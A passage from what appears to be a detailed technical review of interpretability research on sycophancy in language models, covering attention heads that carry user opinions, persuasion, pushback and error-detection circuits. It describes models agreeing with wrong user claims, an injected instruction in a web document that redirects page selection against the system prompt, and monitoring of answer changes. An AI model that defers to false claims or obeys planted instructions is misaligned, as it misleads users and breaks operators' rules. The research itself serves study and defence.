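| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86, at layer 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Pandey shuffled the "agreed" and "disagreed" labels 1,000 times. The real gap exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps at 56% of layers in Gemma, 76% in Mistral and 31% in Llama. He interprets the shrinking excess over chance as a change in how models override the correct answer. In his view, small models first favour the correct answer and then drop it in a distinct later step, while the 70-billion-parameter model spreads the process across many components, so no single step is visible.

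The measure can't really support either half of that account, because it compares two groups of trials without checking whether the model favoured the correct reply in the trials where it agreed. Suppose the log-odds of the correct reply in the disagreeing trials are +15 in a middle layer and +4 at the end, while those in the agreeing trials are −5 throughout. The gap between the groups is then 20 in the middle layer and 9 at the end, so it is 122% larger in the middle layer, even though the model never favoured the correct reply in the agreeing trials and so had no such preference to override.

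The excess can also be zero when override does occur. Suppose both groups are at +3 in the middle layer, and the disagreeing trials end at +4 while the agreeing ones end at −5. The agreeing trials then meet the definition of strict override, but the gap grows from 0 to 9 and the excess is 0%. A value of zero for Llama-3.1-70B is therefore compatible with override in every trial where it agreed. Curves for the agreeing trials alone would show whether override occurred.

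These models also differ in more than size. They come from three developers, vary in depth and training, and include only one model at each size. Halawi and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison of four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that size made no apparent difference to whether stopping early helped. None of their models exceeded 20 billion parameters, and they tested the copying of false examples, so the layer pattern in sycophancy could still change at 70 billion. But Wang's Llama already lacks a clear early lead for the correct answer at 8 billion, so it is hard to attribute the lack of one to large size. Lens curves for the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-3.1, on the same questions and the same kind of trial, would be a fairer test of size.

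If Pandey's trend holds up, cutting off the last layers of larger models wouldn't recover the correct answer, and a monitor designed to detect a correct answer losing its lead would miss most cases in those models. Larger models might still carry the correct answer through every layer, but in a form that the lens can't read.

### What the logit lens misses

The lens reads only what is already in the output matrix's format, which leaves out most of the residual stream. Apart from the final rescaling, its preference for D over B is

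(w_D − w_B) · h

where h is the residual-stream vector and w_D and w_B are the rows of the output matrix for the two letters. Any part of h at right angles to w_D − w_B contributes nothing. With four options, the differences between the logits depend on just three directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The model can store a great deal in the rest, including things that will decide the answer a few layers later.

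A residual stream with two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number is the preference for D over B, and the second holds the information that the answer is helium. The lens reads only the first. After layer 15, the stream is (0, 3), so the lens shows no preference. In the plain run, layer 16 matches helium to its letter and adds (2, 0). D suddenly appears in the lens, although the model found helium earlier. In the opinion run, layer 16 copies the user's letter instead and adds (−2, 0), which makes the stream (−2, 3). The lens now shows B ahead without ever having shown D ahead, and the information about helium is unchanged.

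Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to this problem, because the letter D has no connection with helium until the model links the two. In most of Halawi and colleagues' tasks, the labels were meaningful words, such as "positive", so the lens had a better chance of picking up a partly formed answer. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset and gave false examples, stopping early no longer produced better than random accuracy. This result doesn't clearly demonstrate the blind spot, because the letters had no correct meaning apart from the one the examples gave them, so the model had no reason to favour the "correct" letter at any layer.

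For the same reason, the opinion may already have had an effect in layers 1 to 10, even though Wang's two runs are similar there. The early signal about the user's preference that Chen and colleagues found might not show up in the letter scores.

Still, we can learn something about the correct answer from Wang's curves by comparing the opinion run with the plain run. In the plain run, the lens picks up the correct letter from about layers 16 to 19 onward, so the model normally puts its answer into readable form by that depth. In the opinion run, it doesn't. The model may have found helium without turning it into a letter, or it may never have found helium, and the lens can't show which.

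The tuned lens can detect some information that the logit lens misses because it isn't in the final layer's format. It learns a separate translation for each layer from general text, and Halawi and colleagues describe it as a compromise between the logit lens and a probe. They report that its developers applied it to the false-example tasks and found the same late loss of accuracy in further models. A linear probe looks for the correct answer in any direction, but Halawi and colleagues warn that this test is often easy to pass, especially when the task is easy and the activations have many dimensions. High accuracy with the logit lens shows that the answer lies along a direction from which the model will later read its output, and it implies that a probe would succeed too. A probe's success doesn't imply that the logit lens would succeed, since a probe might find helium at a layer where the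 lens shows no trace of D.

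## Attention heads that carry the user's opinion to the answer

Activation patching can detect an opinion that the logit lens misses, because it measures how a vector affects the final answer, regardless of how the vector encodes its information. Chen and colleagues use patching to find the layer where the user's opinion begins to affect the answer, and then the attention heads that carry that opinion to the last position of the prompt.

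### A run that changes the letter without an opinion

If patching a vector from layer 20 of the plain run into the opinion run restores (D), the patch may have removed a trace of the user's opinion, or it may have copied in an answer the model had already reached in the plain run. To distinguish these cases, Chen and colleagues add a label-swapped run, which contains no opinion. It swaps the labels as in their screening, so helium is now (B) and the model correctly answers (B).

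The answer changes from D to B in both runs, but only one run contains an opinion. A component that matters in both runs probably helps the model select answers in general, while one that matters only in the opinion run probably handles the opinion.

At each layer, Chen and colleagues copy the last position's vector from the plain run into each of the other two runs. They measure the result with the recovery score used in patching, which they call the normalized logit difference.

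Suppose Δ, the logit of D minus the logit of B, is 4 in the plain run, −3 in the opinion run and 0.5 after the patch. The score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch has moved the preference halfway back. But Δ is now above zero, so the model already prefers D to B. The score therefore measures how far the preference shifts, not the share of answers that change.

In the label-swapped run, a high score means that the patch made the model answer incorrectly. The vector carried the letter D, even though D now stands for hydrogen, and the remaining layers didn't correct the mistake.

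The researchers number the layers of Llama-3.1-8B from 0 to 31. Patching the label-swapped run has almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Patching the opinion run begins to restore (D) at about layer 12. So for about five layers, the last position contains something that will lead to (B), while the logit lens still gives all four letters roughly equal probabilities. Chen and colleagues call the early step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval.

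The boundary between the two steps is quite sharp. Chen and colleagues place it after the last layer where the median score in the label-swapped run stays below 0.1. That is layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B, and any threshold between 0.05 and 0.131 gives the same three layers. The logit lens shows a change at the same point in Llama's plain run, where the probability of the correct letter rises from 0.23 at layer 16 to above 0.4 at layer 17.

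However, the label-swapped run shows only the layer at which the last position acquires the answer's letter. If the last position already contained "helium" at layer 14 but not its letter, patching that vector into the label-swapped run would change nothing, because helium is the right answer there too and its letter is B. The score would be zero even though the vector already contained the answer.

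### Early heads and late heads

Chen and colleagues then patch each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads, one at a time. In the label-swapped run, the heads with large effects are at layer 17 and beyond. In the opinion run, the same late heads matter, along with a group several layers earlier. The correlation between a head's effects in the two runs is 0.85 among the late heads but only 0.26 among the early ones. The researchers call the important early heads "opinion heads" and the important late ones "answer retrieval heads".

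To see what these heads contribute, they train linear probes on each head's output:

| | Plain run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | Neither answer strongly readable | User's answer strongly readable, correct answer not |
| Answer retrieval heads | Correct answer strongly readable | User's answer strongly readable |

The retrieval heads therefore carry whichever answer the model is about to give, so a search for heads that merely predict agreement may find heads that deliver the answer rather than heads that bring in the opinion. Chen and colleagues have a related doubt about the heads that Pandey finds in both sycophancy and lying. Pandey found them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, so they may track whether a statement is true.

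An opinion head could carry the answer itself, "hydrogen", in a format that the lens can't decode, or it could carry only a reference such as "the option the user named", which a later layer has to look up in the prompt. Chen and colleagues test which it is by moving head outputs between prompts with unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Only an answer should keep its meaning in another prompt. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer considerably more probable in the second prompt. Moving an opinion head's output had about one fifth of that effect.

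This favours the reference account. The opinion heads are unlikely to be weaker in general, because on the multiple-choice questions the ten strongest heads of each kind had almost equal average effects (about 0.12 on the normalized scale). But a fifth is still more than zero, so the opinion heads may also carry some of the answer's content.

### Removing the opinion heads

On the questions that passed screening, the unaltered model always agreed with the user in the opinion run and always answered correctly in the plain run. When the researchers replaced the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run, agreement fell from 100% to 13.5%.

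Ablation is a stricter test because it adds nothing from the plain run. Setting a single opinion head to zero raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points, while no single ablation lowered accuracy in the plain run by more than 6 points. Guessing among the three options the user didn't suggest would have given only 33% accuracy, so guessing can't explain a 44-point gain. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the agreement with the user and lowered accuracy in the plain run only slightly.

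The opinion signal is less concentrated in the other two models:

| | Agreement after patching the strongest opinion heads | Largest gain from ablating one head | Largest loss in the plain run from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

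In Gemma, bringing agreement down to 13.1% required removing 20 heads. A repair that removes one or two heads might be practical in Llama but not in the other models. The measured side effects cover only factual questions asked without an opinion. They don't include any change in the model's ability to use a correct suggestion from the user, which may depend on the same heads.

Most of these heads are already present before post-training. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model of Llama-3.1-8B and found seven of the same ten opinion heads and nine of the ten retrieval heads. The retrieval heads were about equally strong in both models, but the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, with an average score of 0.116 compared with 0.051.

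The change may come partly from what other components supply to the heads. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) replaced the finished model's query and output weights with the base model's in the heads that mattered most when models followed a wrong hint. The finished model still followed wrong hints about as often as before.

### Other ways of stating an opinion

The helium prompt names the user's answer by its letter, so an opinion head could just be copying "B". Chen and colleagues vary the prompt in three ways and check whether the same early heads have the largest effects.

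| Form of the opinion | Correlation with effects in the original format | Shared heads among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia answer, with no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rebuttal after the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Description of the wrong answer | 0.86 | 8 |

These figures are for Llama, and the other two models show the same pattern. The descriptions are the best evidence against copying because they share no content words with the answer. For example, the user describes hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming it. The researchers also tested for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. None of Llama's ten opinion heads met both criteria for this type.

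A high correlation shows that the same heads matter most in each format, but not how much they matter. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads behind multiple-choice errors played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. They selected heads from the middle and late layers, where many heads probably help choose among listed options, so their result doesn't directly contradict Chen's. But it suggests that part of the multiple-choice mechanism matters less in ordinary conversation.

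Gupta and colleagues also found that the mechanism responds to misleading hints from sources other than the user. They tested four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label. In three models, patching the same eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the resulting errors, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. This fits the behavioural finding that a wrong answer in the prompt changes many of a model's answers even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

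### Pushback that names no answer

When the user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they suggest no wrong answer for an opinion head to carry. Chen and colleagues study this case by taking each head's output just before the model's first answer and patching it in just before the second.

In Llama, the early heads that matter under pushback are mostly different from those that matter under a rebuttal that names an answer. The heads' effects in the two cases have a correlation of only 0.27, and only four of the top ten heads are the same. Restoring the first-round output of some heads brings back the correct answer under pushback but strengthens the wrong one when the user has named it. Probes show that several of these heads strongly encode the original correct answer just before the model switches to another answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress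 the correct answer.

Of their results, this one comes closest to showing active suppression of something the model had right, but the evidence is indirect. The probes don't show whether the head promotes or suppresses D, because it would encode D equally well in either case. The patching results do show a direction, but their score is based on the difference between two logits, so it can rise because D's logit rises or because the replacement answer's logit falls. Even if D's logit rises, the head may have supported D in the first round and merely stopped supporting it in the second, rather than suppressing it.

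A simpler possibility is that a head encodes D because it attends to the model's own reply, "(D)", which is part of the conversation by the second round. Chen and colleagues report no ablation of the pushback heads. Mistral also uses a largely different set of heads under pushback. Gemma gave way in only 12 usable cases, too few to analyse.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests this more directly. It looks for heads that lower the probability of a model's original answer when negation makes the model change it. For one head, the study restored only the part of the output that came from the answer's tokens and measured the old and new answers separately. The old answer's log-probability rose by 0.129, making it about 14% more probable, and the new answer's fell by 0.028. The same test on Chen's pushback heads would show whether they lower the correct answer's probability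 or raise another answer's.

Other work supports the idea that pushback uses a partly separate route. Gupta and colleagues patched their hint-following heads in conversations where the model retracted a correct answer after a challenge. This reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B but only 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 50% threshold they had set in advance for success. When they blocked attention to the challenge and the assistant's reply to it in one band of six layers, Llama's retractions fell from 37% to zero, so the user's objection has to pass through attention in those layers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this result. It found that heads linked to such reversals attend strongly to the user's disagreement.

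### How a passage redirects the heads that choose an option

Chen's experiments show that an early signal changes what the retrieval heads deliver. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a change happens in more detail, using persuasive passages instead of one-line opinions. Each of its 489 factual questions comes with nine passages that argue for the same wrong option by logic, credibility or emotion. On questions that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly, the passages made it choose the wrong option 42.5% of the time. The rates for the other three models ranged from 30.2% in Gemma-3-12B to 54.6% in OLMo-2-7B.

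They ran the model with the passage and with a neutral sentence, then patched each head's output from the neutral run into the passage run. In Llama-3-8B, patching one head in layer 17 raised the correct option's probability by 47.3 points on average, and patching the next best head raised it by 12.0. Sun and colleagues call such heads decision heads. Chen found that answer retrieval also begins at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model.

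A decision head could weigh the evidence for each option or copy whichever option it attends to. The researchers found that the option tokens already encode which option they represent before the head acts, and that the head passes this code on almost unchanged. If the head only copies, correcting its attention should work nearly as well as correcting its whole output. To test this, they patched in only the attention weights from the neutral run and left the vectors the head reads from as they were under persuasion.

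The table gives the average rise in probability, in percentage points:

| Decision head | Whole output, questions | Attention only, questions | Attention only, web documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.3 | 42.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7 | 56.9 | 22.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 36.4 | 27.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, first head | 28.4 | 19.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, second head | 36.1 | 28.2 | 10.5 |

On the factual questions, correcting the attention alone gives 70% to 89% of the full effect, so most of the damage comes from where the head attends.

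The web documents come from a separate task, in which the model picks the best of four retrieved pages for a search query. Sun and colleagues added a paragraph to one page, calling that page the most authoritative source and instructing the model to choose it. The models changed their choice in 31% to 59% of cases, even though the system prompt said not to follow instructions inside documents. For this task, the table shows how much the probability rose for the page that the model chose without the added paragraph.

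### A single feature that directs attention

An attention head gives each option token a score, and the token with the highest score gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues approximate the decision head's score for option j as

score(j) ≈ c · (u_q · r_last) · (u_k · r_j)

where r_last is the vector at the last position, r_j is the vector at the option's token, u_q and u_k are fixed directions, and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option and their product is positive, so the ranking depends only on u_k · r_j. This single number is what the researchers call the option-routing feature. If helium has a value of 2.0 and hydrogen 1.2, the head copies helium. If a passage raises hydrogen to 2.6, the head copies hydrogen, even though nothing about helium has changed. (The values are invented.)

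To test the feature, they removed it from all the tokens that the head could attend to and then added eight standard deviations of it to one option. The models chose that option between 56% and 90% of the time on the factual questions, compared with 25% by chance. Random directions had no such effect. This shows that the feature can control the choice, but the added amount was far more than normal variation, so the test doesn't show how much ordinary persuasion depends on the feature.

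In another experiment, Sun and colleagues took natural passages and replaced the wrong answer's name with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus. They kept only the versions where the model answered correctly. They then took the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens and patched them from the anonymised run into the original one. In Llama, this raised the correct answer's probability by 37.8 points, or 46% of the gap between the runs. They also patched whole layers before the decision heads. Most of the effect disappeared when they held those heads' attention fixed, so the earlier layers act largely by redirecting that attention.

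In Chen's experiments, early heads write the opinion to the last position, while in Sun's they change the option tokens. The order of the prompt may explain this difference. Sun's passage comes before the options, so the option tokens can take in information from it. In Chen's multi-turn conversations, the opinion comes after the options. Because tokens can attend only to earlier positions, the opinion can't change the option tokens and has to act through a later position. Placing the same opinion before the options in one prompt and after them in another would test this explanation.

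### The cost of making the heads less responsive

Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the decision heads. It extracts two features from each token and uses them to adjust the head's attention score, while the model's original weights stay fixed. On new questions, accuracy under persuasion rose from 53.7% to 75.1% in Llama, from 48.8% to 90.1% in OLMo, by 12 points in Gemma and by 23 points in Qwen. The models kept at least 95% of their answers to questions without a persuasive passage. Corrections trained on two kinds of appeal also improved accuracy on the third.

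On the web documents, a separately trained correction reduced selection of the manipulated page by 29 to 47 percentage points. But it also changed 18% to 32% of the choices among unmanipulated pages.

A correction to these heads could also affect how a model responds to good reasons for changing its answer. Sun and colleagues gave the models ambiguous stories in which the right answer was "cannot be determined", then added a sentence that settled the question. The same heads helped make this justified change. In Llama, patching the decision head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one was enough to produce the informative version's correct answer in 44.6% of cases. The passages used to train the correction argued only for wrong answers, so the training did nothing to preserve the model's response to arguments for correct ones.

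Gupta and colleagues show this trade-off with a cruder intervention. In Gemma-2-2B, they cut attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions added and 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added.

### Biased retrieval, override and erasure

For stated opinions, Chen's results support biased retrieval over strict override. This is because the opinion reaches the last position before any letter has an advantage, and the correct answer is never ahead in the lens readout. The main gap is that helium might reach the last position without its letter.

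Sun and colleagues describe persuasion as overriding factual knowledge, but their mechanism is also a form of biased retrieval. They report that the decision head's output "jumps" from the correct option to the one the passage argues for. This jump is a difference between two separate runs, one with the passage and one without, so it doesn't show that the persuaded model first selected the correct option and then dropped it.

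Pushback remains the best candidate for override, but Chen's evidence doesn't establish that it is override. The pushback heads come before the layer where answers normally become visible in the lens. If they suppress D there, they may prevent it from ever taking the lead, which would be biased retrieval away from an answer instead of toward one. Lens curves for the model's second answer would help distinguish override from biased retrieval.

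None of these results supports erasure, but one that Sun and colleagues obtained with a probe doesn't rule it out at the option tokens either. When a passage had persuaded the model, they could still train a probe on the decision heads' input to distinguish tokens of the correct option from tokens of the option the passage favoured, and it was right 81% to 90% of the time on new questions. Because the probe only had to separate those two kinds of token, it could have succeeded by recognising the option the passage argued for, without any information about which answer was true.

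## Attention heads that respond to false statements

A model can contain information that distinguishes the correct option from the user's option without treating the user's option as false. Pandey argues that models do treat it as false and agree anyway. In his example, a model agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Under what he calls blind agreement, the model has learned to agree with users and doesn't distinguish their false beliefs from true ones. Under what he calls "registered-but-overridden", the model detects the error with the same components it uses for any false statement, but later components still produce agreement. He concludes that the second account holds in all twelve open models he studied.

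"Overridden" is used in a looser sense here. A model could detect that Sydney is the wrong answer for Australia's capital without ever favouring Canberra, so an error signal would also be consistent with biased retrieval.

Pandey's paper appeared as a preprint in April 2026. The website of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, lists it, but the listing doesn't show whether it is in the main programme or a workshop.

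### Ranking heads by how much their output changes

Pandey starts with two sets of 200 prompt pairs about trivia questions. In the first set, the user gives an answer to a question and asks, "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one prompt of each pair and right in the other. The second set uses different questions and asks whether a statement is true or false, without including a user's opinion.

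For every attention head, he averages what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token, first over the prompts with wrong answers and then over those with right answers. The head's importance is the length of the difference:

importance = ‖average output for wrong answers − average output for right answers‖

As a hypothetical example, if a head adds (3, 1) on average for wrong answers and (0, −3) for right ones, the difference is (3, 4) and the importance is 5. Swapping the two averages would also give 5, so the score measures how strongly a head responds to the difference between right and wrong answers, but not whether it pushes the model toward agreeing or objecting.

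Pandey ranks the heads separately on the two sets and counts how many appear near the top of both rankings. He takes about the square root of the total number of heads from the top of each ranking, so that chance alone would produce about one match. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 are the same in both rankings.

| Model | Heads in total | Length of each list | Heads in both lists |
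|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |

Across the twelve models, which have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. It remained far above chance in all eight models where Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer, so it isn't just a result of important heads clustering in the same layers. He also found similar overlaps in the two models he tested on a second set of trivia questions.

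The overlap depends largely on judging correctness. When he replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another factual task that still required judging correctness, 13 of the 15 heads still matched, but only five did when he removed that judgement. Some of the shared signal is more general, though. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, he used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and compared the 100 features that responded most in each task. The user-opinion task shared 41 of them with the true-or-false task and 24 with a task about whether film reviews were positive.

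### From shared heads to shared connections

A head whose output changes a lot may have little effect on the answer. To check this, Pandey patched heads one at a time in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between a head's importance score and its causal effect was between 0.41 and 0.61. When he ranked the heads by causal effect instead, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. An overlap of 3 is more than chance would produce, but it is much weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the 21 of 32 in the table.

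He then used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output along a single connection, either to one later head or directly to the output step, instead of for everything that comes after it. This measures the causal effect of each connection. The effects in the user-opinion task and the true-or-false task had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and the same correlation across 229 connections in Phi-4. Connections from Phi-4's shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while those from other heads restored almost none.

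This is good evidence that the two models evaluate a user's claim in much the same way as a bare statement. It's less informative about how they come to agree with the user, because both tasks involve judging a trivia answer. A few very strong connections can also bring a correlation of this kind close to 1, even if many weak ones differ.

Pandey calls the true-or-false contrast "factual lying", although the model only judges a statement in that task and doesn't lie. He therefore adds a test of instructed lying in seven models, where the prompt tells a "dishonest assistant" to assert a given wrong answer. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads match those from the user-opinion task, and the rank correlation between the two tasks across all heads is between 0.73 and 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections again correlate above 0.97 with those in the other tasks.

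In the instructed lying task, the prompt that asks for a lie contains a wrong answer, but the comparison prompt, which tells an honest assistant to answer truthfully, does not. Some heads may therefore respond to the wrong answer itself rather than to the instruction to lie, as they do in the other two tasks. Pandey used only one template per model. Naming the same wrong answer in both prompts would separate the two effects.

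### A different direction for matters of opinion

Pandey compared prompts that agree and disagree with claims that have no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Many of the same heads ranked highly in the five models he tested. But the direction for agreement on opinions was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. The top heads' outputs in the user-opinion and true-or-false tasks were more similar, with average cos similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 across models. Still, in five of the six models he measured, at least one of the top 20 heads had outputs in somewhat opposite directions in the two tasks.

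He takes the opinion result as evidence that these heads do more than write a single "truth direction". If the sycophancy direction represented deference to the user in general, we might expect it to also appear when the model agrees with the user about pizza. It aligns with factual correctness but not with agreement on opinions, which suggests that it mainly represents whether the user's claim is false.

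When Pandey silenced the heads common to all three tasks, agreement on opinions fell only slightly, by 2 points in Gemma-2-2B and by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, a later release of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. He does not claim that these heads play a consistent role in such agreement.

### Silencing the shared heads

In the central experiment, Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that "the circuit controls deference, not knowledge".

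The rise in agreement after these heads were silenced suggests that they normally help Gemma object to a false claim. Pandey also writes that they are needed for "resisting user pressure". But he writes in his conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also "drive agreement with it". If they drove agreement in Gemma, silencing them should have reduced it.

Another of Pandey's interventions supports the first description. He took the average difference between activations for wrong and right opinions, which he calls the sycophancy direction, and projected it out of the residual stream. In Gemma-2-27B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 10.5% to 100%. The direction is therefore better described as an objection to the claim than as a tendency to agree. Pandey also found that in Gemma one end of the shared direction makes words such as "none" and "nothing" more likely in the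 output, while the other end makes "yes" and "agreed" more likely.

The effect varies between models. The table shows how far silencing the heads shifted the logits toward agreement. Negative numbers are shifts toward disagreement. The comparison heads are randomly chosen heads with equally large output weights.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Comparison heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
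| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

In five of the six models, the shared heads seem to reduce agreement, though in Mistral only slightly more than the comparison heads do. The exception is Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong opinion before the intervention. Silencing its 25 shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points.

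That result better fits the "drive agreement" interpretation, but a second intervention complicates it. When Pandey replaced the same heads' outputs with their averages, Qwen still agreed every time. Averaging removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt, including any signal that the user is wrong, but keeps the heads' typical output. So the agreement may depend on that typical output rather than on the error signal. Pandey attributes the lack of change to a ceiling effect, but a rate of 100% could still have fallen.

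His most direct evidence that the heads can produce agreement comes from the opposite procedure. He silenced every attention head, then restored the top shared heads one by one. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B to its normal rate of agreement, about 32% in that test. In Phi-4, restoring a single head led to 41% agreement, although the intact model agreed only 1% of the time. But a model with almost no working heads can barely move information between positions, so the way it arrives at a "yes" may have little to do with how the intact model does. In Mistral-7B, restoring the heads never produced agreement.

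### What unchanged accuracy shows

Pandey uses the stable accuracy to argue that silencing the heads leaves the model's knowledge intact. Besides Gemma-2-2B, he cites Qwen2.5-32B, where accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.5%, and Qwen3-8B, where it stayed at 50%.

The last figure is almost uninformative. If half the statements are true, a model can score 50% by guessing or by always answering "true". Qwen3-8B had no measurable ability on this test that it could lose. It also agreed with all the wrong opinions and all the claims about matters of taste, so it may have given the same reply to every prompt.

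The figures for the other two models are more useful because both began almost 20 points above chance. Their stable accuracy doesn't rule out changes on individual questions, since each model may have gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that these heads detect errors. Pandey selected them partly because their output differs so much between true and false statements, yet Gemma judges such statements just as well without them. Earlier components may detect the error and pass the result on through several routes. This fits his analysis of attention in Gemma, where the top shared heads attend to the same positions, mostly punctuation and fixed words of the prompt, whether the user is right or wrong. He infers that the information about correctness is already there when the heads read it. If so, the heads pass on a judgement made elsewhere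 in the model, which would help explain why removing them affects the reply to "Am I correct?" but not the true-or-false task.

Measuring how often Gemma agrees with correct opinions would help check the "deference" interpretation. If silencing the heads also made Gemma say "yes" more often to users who were right, the intervention might have weakened its ability to say "no" in general. A change limited to wrong opinions would be better evidence that the heads specifically help the model reject errors.

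### Whether the error signal is there when the model agrees

The claim that a model registers an error and agrees anyway concerns the trials in which it agreed, but the head ranking averages over all prompts, regardless of the model's reply. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of wrong opinions in the silencing experiment, so its averages probably come mostly from cases where it objected.

Suppose a head's output shifts by 1 whenever Gemma rejects a wrong opinion and by 0 whenever it accepts one. Because Gemma rejects 72% of wrong opinions, the average shift is 0.72, which could easily put the head near the top of the ranking even though its output never shifts when the model agrees. Trials that end in agreement affect the average even less in Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed only 3.5% of the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with the models failing to detect the error every time they agreed.

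Pandey's layer-by-layer analysis separates trials by outcome, but it shows only that the model leaned less toward the correct reply on trials where it went on to agree with the false claim. We would expect the same result if the error signal were weaker or absent on those trials.

Some of the agreement may also come from ignorance. Pandey doesn't describe any screening for questions the model can answer. With 69% accuracy on the true-or-false test, Gemma misjudged 31% of the statements. If those errors fell equally on true and false statements, it accepted about 31% of false statements with no user involved, slightly more than the 28% of wrong opinions it agreed with. On that comparison, there would be no sycophantic agreement left to explain before the heads are silenced. (On a separate set of questions, Gemma agreed with 52% of wrong opinions, so ignorance may not explain its agreement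 everywhere.)

Qwen3-8B provides the best evidence for Pandey's account here. If it agreed as consistently on the ranking prompts as it did on the test prompts, its averages for wrong opinions come entirely from trials in which it agreed. Its heads still respond differently to right and wrong opinions, and 25 of the top 34 are also top heads in the true-or-false task. Something in the model therefore tracks correctness even though its replies don't reflect it. But its accuracy is at chance, so we can't use its answers to confirm that it had the knowledge to identify the wrong opinions.

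Gupta and colleagues avoid much of this problem by selecting heads only on questions that the model answered correctly without a hint and incorrectly with one. They rank each head by how many of those switches it reverses. A test of Pandey's hypothesis should likewise be limited to questions the model reliably answers correctly. It could compare the heads' output when the model accepts a wrong opinion, when it rejects one, and when the user is right. If the error signal were as strong when the model accepts a wrong opinion as when it rejects one, that would support his account. If the signal for accepted wrong opinions were no stronger than when the user is right, the model would be agreeing without detecting the error.

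### Heads for truth and heads for opinions

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". Their objection is based on Pandey's choice of prompts. The user states an opinion in both conditions, and only its truth differs. A head that carried the user's answer to the end of the prompt would do so whether the answer was right or wrong. Its average output over 200 questions with different answers could be much the same in both conditions, in which case it would rank low.

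Chen identified opinion heads by comparing runs with and without an opinion, and silencing them lowers agreement. Silencing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B raises agreement. These results are compatible if one group of heads carries the user's answer and the other an objection to it. Both studies analyse Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so researchers could compare the lists of heads directly.

Pandey accepts part of this description. He builds his true-or-false direction the same way earlier researchers built a "truth direction", and he argues that the sycophancy direction is related to it but not identical, since the cosines are well below 1. This shows that the two tasks differ in some way, but not that the difference involves giving in to the user, because the prompts are also worded differently and call for different replies. In his own control, the overlap shrank from 13 heads to five once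 the task no longer involved correctness, which supports Chen's reading.

The objection undermines the claim that truth-tracking heads also produce the agreement. It does less to weaken the claim that the model registers errors, which requires such heads to exist.

### Larger models and other kinds of pressure

Pandey describes the shared heads in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models as sufficient but not necessary. Patching in their activations from prompts with correct answers restored about 13% of the difference between the conditions, while patching random heads had little effect or moved the result the other way. "Sufficient" here means that the heads have a measurable effect on their own, not that they restore the whole difference.

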